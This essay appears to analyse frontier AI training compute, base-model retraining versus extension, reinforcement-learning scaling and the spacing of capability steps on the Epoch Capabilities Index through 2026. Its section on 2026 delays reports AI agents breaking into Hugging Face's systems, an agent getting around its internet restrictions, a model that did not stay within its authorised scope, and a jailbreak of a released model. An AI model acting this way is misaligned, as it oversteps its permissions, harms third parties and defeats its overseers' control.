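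The compute figures cover only the chips that adjusted the parameters, which made up about 30% of the cost. They also depend on when the count starts. If the team had restarted after five months, the usual method would have left out the compute used before the restart, even though the project would have used the same total.

### When a fresh run is cheaper

The main cost of extending a model is that it keeps part of an old recipe. Suppose a model took one unit of compute and the developer wants the equivalent of s units. If it continues with the old recipe, it needs s − 1 more. A fresh run whose methods are a times as efficient needs s / a. Continuing is cheaper as long as

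s < a / (a − 1)

The table gives the largest step for which continuing is cheaper. The middle column uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. The last column uses the 30% yearly improvement suggested in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026.

| Age of the recipe | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 1.3x a year |
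|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.2x | 16x |
| 6 months | 2.4x | 8.1x |
| 1 year | 1.5x | 4.3x |
| 2 years | 1.1x | 2.4x |

The essay's lower figure covers only architectures and other parts of the core learning method. Its author argues that the higher estimates credit the years since 2018 with gains from a single earlier change, the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This happens because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Excluding that switch, the essay puts the total improvement since 2018 at less than tenfold. The author admits to having no experience training such models, so this is a reasoned guess.

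The lower figure may still be more relevant here, because only improvements that need a new network or a new start count against extending a model. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, which a developer can add to an old model. A tenfold step still favours a fresh run in every cell but one, because the old model then supplies at most a tenth of the compute needed. Extending a model therefore makes most sense for small, frequent steps.

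### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried both approaches in 2025. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a new and much larger base model. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster was big enough for the tenfold increase the company was aiming for, so it had to train on several at once, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token.

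GPT-4.5, the larger base model, improved about as much as the trend predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the scores of eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate what ten times GPT-4's pretraining should achieve, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded that estimate. But Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

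GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, very likely with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns on post-training than on pretraining. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so tripling post-training was much cheaper than tripling pretraining. From September 2024, reasoning methods made it at least as useful. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods performs about as well as a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them.

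OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experiments and training tasks to do so. A larger model takes longer and costs more to run on each task, and Anthropic was winning customers who wanted help with programming. Other companies held back too, and most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

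A simplified calculation shows why this advantage could not last. If tripling the compute for either stage brings the same gain, a developer gets the most from a budget by splitting it evenly. Moving from $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to $101 million on each roughly halves the pretraining compute but multiplies the post-training compute by about 50. The net gain is equivalent to about 25 times more compute in either stage, with the same total spending. After that, any further gain requires a larger budget. Real returns won't be exactly equal, and Epoch AI calls its own figures rough, but a developer can move to the best ratio only once.

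Epoch AI expected post-training to catch up within little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, it did take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute than Grok 4, and Astra took an estimated two to five times as much as Grok 4.

### The base models of 2026

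OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud", on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 all extended older base models, and that OpenAI went 14 months between releases of new base models.

Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's architecture, number of parameters, training data or methods, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The clues suggest that a new base model need not be giant. GPT-5.5 costs customers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also claims in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that the model produces tokens as fast as GPT-5.4, although larger models are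 often slower. Newer chips and cheaper ways of running models could account for some of the price difference, so outsiders can't work out the model's size from its prices.

At xAI, Grok 4.8 went through a pretraining stage, but Elon Musk's remarks leave open whether the company started that model from nothing.

### How long reinforcement learning can keep growing

As long as reinforcement learning is a small part of a model's training, a developer can increase it many times over and hardly change the total. The table shows how much a tenfold increase adds.

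| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in the model's total compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1x |
| 20% (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5x |
| 100% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that with further increases like this, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs by 2026. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year.

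Developers haven't published the figures needed to test this directly, but the early pace can't have continued. Growth of 10x every four months from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2025 would have reached about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by November 2026, around 25 times what all of Colossus 2 could do in 100 days.

OpenAI's published scores on mathematics tests rise by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If that holds, a gain that took four months in 2025 would take about 20 months with compute growing 4x a year. Better tasks or training methods could shorten the wait, and Epoch AI thinks these may have driven much of the progress so far.

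Longer tasks, however, use more tokens per attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that o3 may have written about a million tokens per attempt at tasks that take people an hour and a half. DeepSeek's 2 trillion tokens would cover only 2 million such attempts, compared with 200 million at the 10,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes for a typical attempt in Phi-4-reasoning's training. Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so reinforcement learning reaches a record dollar cost while its FLOP count is still well below that of pretraining.

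A record amount of reinforcement learning need not be one giant job, however. In OpenAI Five's training, one group of chips adjusted the network, another chose the moves, and a separate group of processors ran the games. Each group cost about the same, and they exchanged data continuously without waiting for one another. Data only a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably. Signals between distant sites take milliseconds, so a developer could plausibly spread the model's attempts at tasks over several sites, pause training when customers need the chips, and release improved versions along the way.

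The base model is harder to divide up because it's of little use until most of its pretraining is done. The even-split calculation gives a rough idea of when a new one becomes worthwhile. If a developer has used one unit of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning, and has b more units available, putting them all into reinforcement learning multiplies the model's effective compute by 1 + b. Training a new model with an even split gives (b/2)² times the old model's effective compute. This is the larger gain once b exceeds about 4.8, or 2.4 times the total compute used to train the old model.

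If the compute available for a model grows 4x a year, that point comes after about eight months. If it grows 2.5x a year, as the computing power of newly sold chips does, that point comes after almost a year. Better methods would make it come sooner, while the experiments needed to prepare a new base model would delay it. OpenAI's 14 months suggest that preparation, or a shortage of chips, had a larger effect than this calculation allows for.

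## How releases are spaced, and how large the steps in capability are

In the 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI released at least five models that apparently extended older base models. Customers got a new version every few months but a new base model only about once a year. The frequency of a developer's releases is therefore a poor guide to how often it trains a large model from scratch.

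Release dates also don't show when a model was ready. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model in April 2026, but the public got a version only in June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic split that release into two products, and did the same with its successor in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the released model as a variant of one that Anthropic calls Model 3, and mentions an internal Model 4 with fairly similar abilities.

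### How the capabilities index works

Comparing capability steps over several years requires a common scale, because tests that were hard in 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that when several models have taken the same benchmarks, their scores show which benchmarks are harder. A model scores higher on the index if it does better on harder benchmarks, and it need not have taken all of them.

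The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. A model with capability C has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number *a* measures how steeply a benchmark's scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI uses all the known results to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

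On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, one at 170 would score 98%, and one at 180 would score 99.8%. The last ten points of capability add less than two percentage points to the score, so a benchmark is a poor way to compare models that have nearly mastered it.

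### The record holders since GPT-4

The table lists every model that had the highest score at its release. Epoch AI took the scores from the index on 1 September 2026, except for the last two, which its *Data Insights* published in rounded form two weeks later.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days since last record | Capability step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
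| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 352 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 | 40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | 38 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 84 | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 | 98 | 2.0 |
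| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 22 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 |
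| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 164 | 84 | about 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 166 | 2 | about 2 |

GPT-4 led for almost a year, and no model since has led for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks.

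Longer gaps between releases have not meant larger steps in capability. The longest gap ended with a step of 0.3 points, one of the two smallest in the table. Since o1, the steps have averaged 1.8 points and none has exceeded 3.2. Training runs that set compute records have not reliably produced record scores either. Grok 3 and Grok 4, the last two such runs with a public compute estimate, never led the index. Grok 3 scored 139.1 when o1 was already at 142.7, and Grok 4 scored 146.9, just below o3-pro.

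### A new method or a larger run?

The two largest capability steps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, within about three months of each other. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and o1-preview scored 135.8, which was 5.8 points above the previous record. By December 2024, o1 was about eight points above the trend for models without reasoning training, or more than a year of progress at the old rate.

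The training method is probably the main cause. Two pairs of models allow a fairly clean comparison, because the models in each pair share a base model. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, made by adding reinforcement learning to V3, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later, a gain of 6.6 points. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, one with reasoning training and one without, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. Both gains are about as large as OpenAI's two record steps, and R1's extra training cost little compared with V3's pretraining.

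A larger run without the new method produced a much smaller gain. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had aimed to train with ten times its previous compute, scored 137.6 in February 2025, only a point above o1-mini, a much smaller model released five months earlier.

The new method doesn't always produce a large gain. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2, and its reasoning version, released a month later, scored 136.2. The scores are uncertain, and the 90% interval for o1-preview is 132.2 to 139.3. Some of the gain comes from the extra computing that reasoning models do before they answer, not from training.

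Reasoning methods also seem to have sped up progress for longer than a one-off jump would. Epoch AI's fitted lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The line for reasoning models starts with o1-mini, so it includes the second jump, but progress from o1 to Astra still averaged 13.6 points a year.

The timing of the acceleration is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. On METR's tests, which measure how long a task AI models can complete, progress sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method assumes progress changed speed on a single date, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

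### What a tenfold step in compute should yield

If returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, k, whatever the starting size:

capability step = k × log₁₀(step in compute)

We can't estimate k by comparing models from different developers, because their methods differ too much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored about three points higher. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

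A better approach is to compare models of different sizes that one developer released together, since these probably share most of their methods. Epoch AI has compute estimates for OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The Llama rows use parameter counts instead, which are a good substitute for compute if Meta trained all the models in a family on the same amount of text.

| Models compared | Release | Ratio in size or compute | Capability step | Points per tenfold |
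|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | July 2023 | 10x | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | July 2024 | 8.8x | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | July 2024 | 5.8x | 3.5 | 5 |
| gpt-oss, 20b to 120b | August 2025 | 8.9x | 3.9 | 4 |

Small models gain much more from extra size than large ones do. On this evidence k is about 4 or 5 at the upper end, though each comparison uses only two models. The 90% interval for the largest Llama model is six points wide, which is larger than the step.

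The trend in models without reasoning training gives a similar figure. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute grew by 1.1 to 1.2 factors of ten a year. Progress of six points a year then implies five to six points per tenfold increase in effective compute. GPT-4.5 also fits this trend, since it scored 11.4 points above GPT-4 after two years, and ten times the compute and algorithms nine times better would together be almost two factors of ten.

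If a tenfold larger run adds five points, the gain equals a little over four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A developer that skipped a record run and took a hundredfold step after 34 months would gain about ten points from the extra compute, while the leading score would rise by about 40 points over the same period if the trend continued. Most of the improvement would therefore come from other sources, including better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and a developer could release much of it before the larger run.

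This may underestimate the value of compute today. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and it may work better on a larger base model, so scaling up each could raise the returns to the other. If growth in effective compute explained all of the recent gain of 14 points a year, k would be 12 or 13, and a hundredfold step would be worth about 25 points. The true value of k for current models is probably between 5 and 13, and the public data can't narrow that range much further.

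A tenfold step might not stand out in the index. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 165.3 on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. If a run ten times larger than the trend assumes had added five points, the model would have scored about 170, still inside that range. A hundredfold step that added ten points would have put the score clearly outside it. Astra scored 166, almost on the trend, although its training run was probably the largest up to then.

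### Why the index could hide a jump

The index tracks the best score from any developer, so progress looks smoother than it does at any one company. Suppose three developers each improve by 14 points a year and release a model every six months, with their releases staggered two months apart. Each company's customers see steps of seven points, but the top score rises by only 2.3 points every two months. If one company doubled the time between its releases, the top score would still rise regularly.

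Saturated benchmarks can also hide progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a much better model could gain at most two percentage points there. Its index score would depend on whichever harder benchmarks it had been tested on, and new ones take time to write. The index is therefore likely to underestimate a large improvement near the top of its range until harder tests are available.

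Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has scored 154.0, 153.4 and 153.1 in different editions. One edition gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so it did not set a record. By September its score had risen to 162.5 and it was in the lead. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, and notes that some records would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

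Whether Astra was a large capability step also depends on the choice of tests. A single scale combines different skills. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's index put Astra four points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the general index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but made large gains on a separate index for coding agents.

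### Steps within one company

The table of OpenAI's main series shows whether new base models produce larger steps in capability. It leaves out the more expensive Pro versions, which use more computing per answer, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model.

| Model | Release | Score | Days since previous | Capability step | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | | | extended |
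| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 98 | −0.4 | extended |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 28 | 3.7 | extended |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 84 | 3.2 | extended |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 49 | 2.2 | new |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 77 | 2.4 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 56 | about 4 | probably new |

GPT-5.5 had a new base model but was a smaller step in capability than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, which extended older ones. Astra was the largest step, but only slightly larger than GPT-5.2. OpenAI's statement that Astra brings together large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning suggests a new base model. So does its price, which is 2.5 times that of Sol, although companies can raise prices for other reasons. A new base model may still matter more than its first score suggests, if later rounds of reinforcement learning can improve it more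 than they could an older one.

The step from one numbered generation to the next is much larger. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored almost 24 points higher. Epoch AI found large gains on the leading benchmarks of the time both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gain felt smaller to many users, probably because OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between. Without those releases, the public would have seen the same progress as a single step of almost 24 points.

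Google's steps have been less even. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine points above Gemini 2.0 Pro only seven weeks after it, as Google moved its main model to reasoning methods. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points above the June 2025 version of 2.5 Pro. Both set records, but they raised the record by only 2.0 and 2.8 points. Recently Google has moved towards small, frequent releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Gemini 4 Neon in November as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task, and as a further acceleration of Google's release schedule.

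Anthropic's Opus models have improved by different amounts over similar intervals. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.0 points higher. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after Opus 4.6 and scored only 0.9 points higher. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute went into either model, so the difference in gains could reflect a larger run, a better method, or a decision about which finished model to release.

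### Delays in 2026 that had nothing to do with cost

In 2026, safety concerns and government pressure delayed both training and releases. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its June release because of a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards). Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

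OpenAI interrupted training after two incidents involving its agents. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.

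A week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next public version was GPT-6.2 Astra. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis had tested it and ranked it second on its index, together with GPT-6.2 Sol.

These delays are hard to see in the release record. GPT-6.2 Astra came at most 76 days after Astra, about the same as the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the news reports, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had skipped a version and paused training. Fable 5 led the index for 84 days, the longest lead since o1's. OpenAI's August pause fell within that period, but it is unclear how much it lengthened the lead.

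### How holding back a model enlarges the next step

A developer whose models improve steadily can make the steps between public models larger by releasing them less often. If its best internal model improves by r points a year and it releases its best model at the time every T years, each release improves on the last by r × T points.

| Time between releases | Public step at 14 points a year |
|---|---|
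| 2 months | 2.3 |
| 4 months (one release skipped) | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | 14 |

A longer wait between releases makes the step in capability larger only if the developer keeps training in the meantime and then releases its newest model. If it stops training, or releases the model it had been holding, the public gets the same step later. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could have made the next step larger, while its training pauses would have made it smaller.

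Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest case of a public step that probably exaggerated the pace of internal progress. Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on 28 May, and twelve days later Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 4.8 points higher. But Anthropic had been sharing the Mythos preview with selected organisations since April. The index has no score for the preview, so it is unclear how much the step exaggerated the pace. Fable 5 raised the combined record by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

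A developer can also release a weaker model than its best one. Mowshowitz reports that an early version of Model 3, which METR tested, was better at AI research than the Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic released. So the public step in capability was smaller than the internal one, at least in AI research.

Price and speed help somewhat to distinguish a larger run from a delayed release. Astra's higher price suggests a larger model. Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and produces text up to 30% faster, so a much larger base model is unlikely. Prices are as rough a guide here as they were for GPT-5.5.
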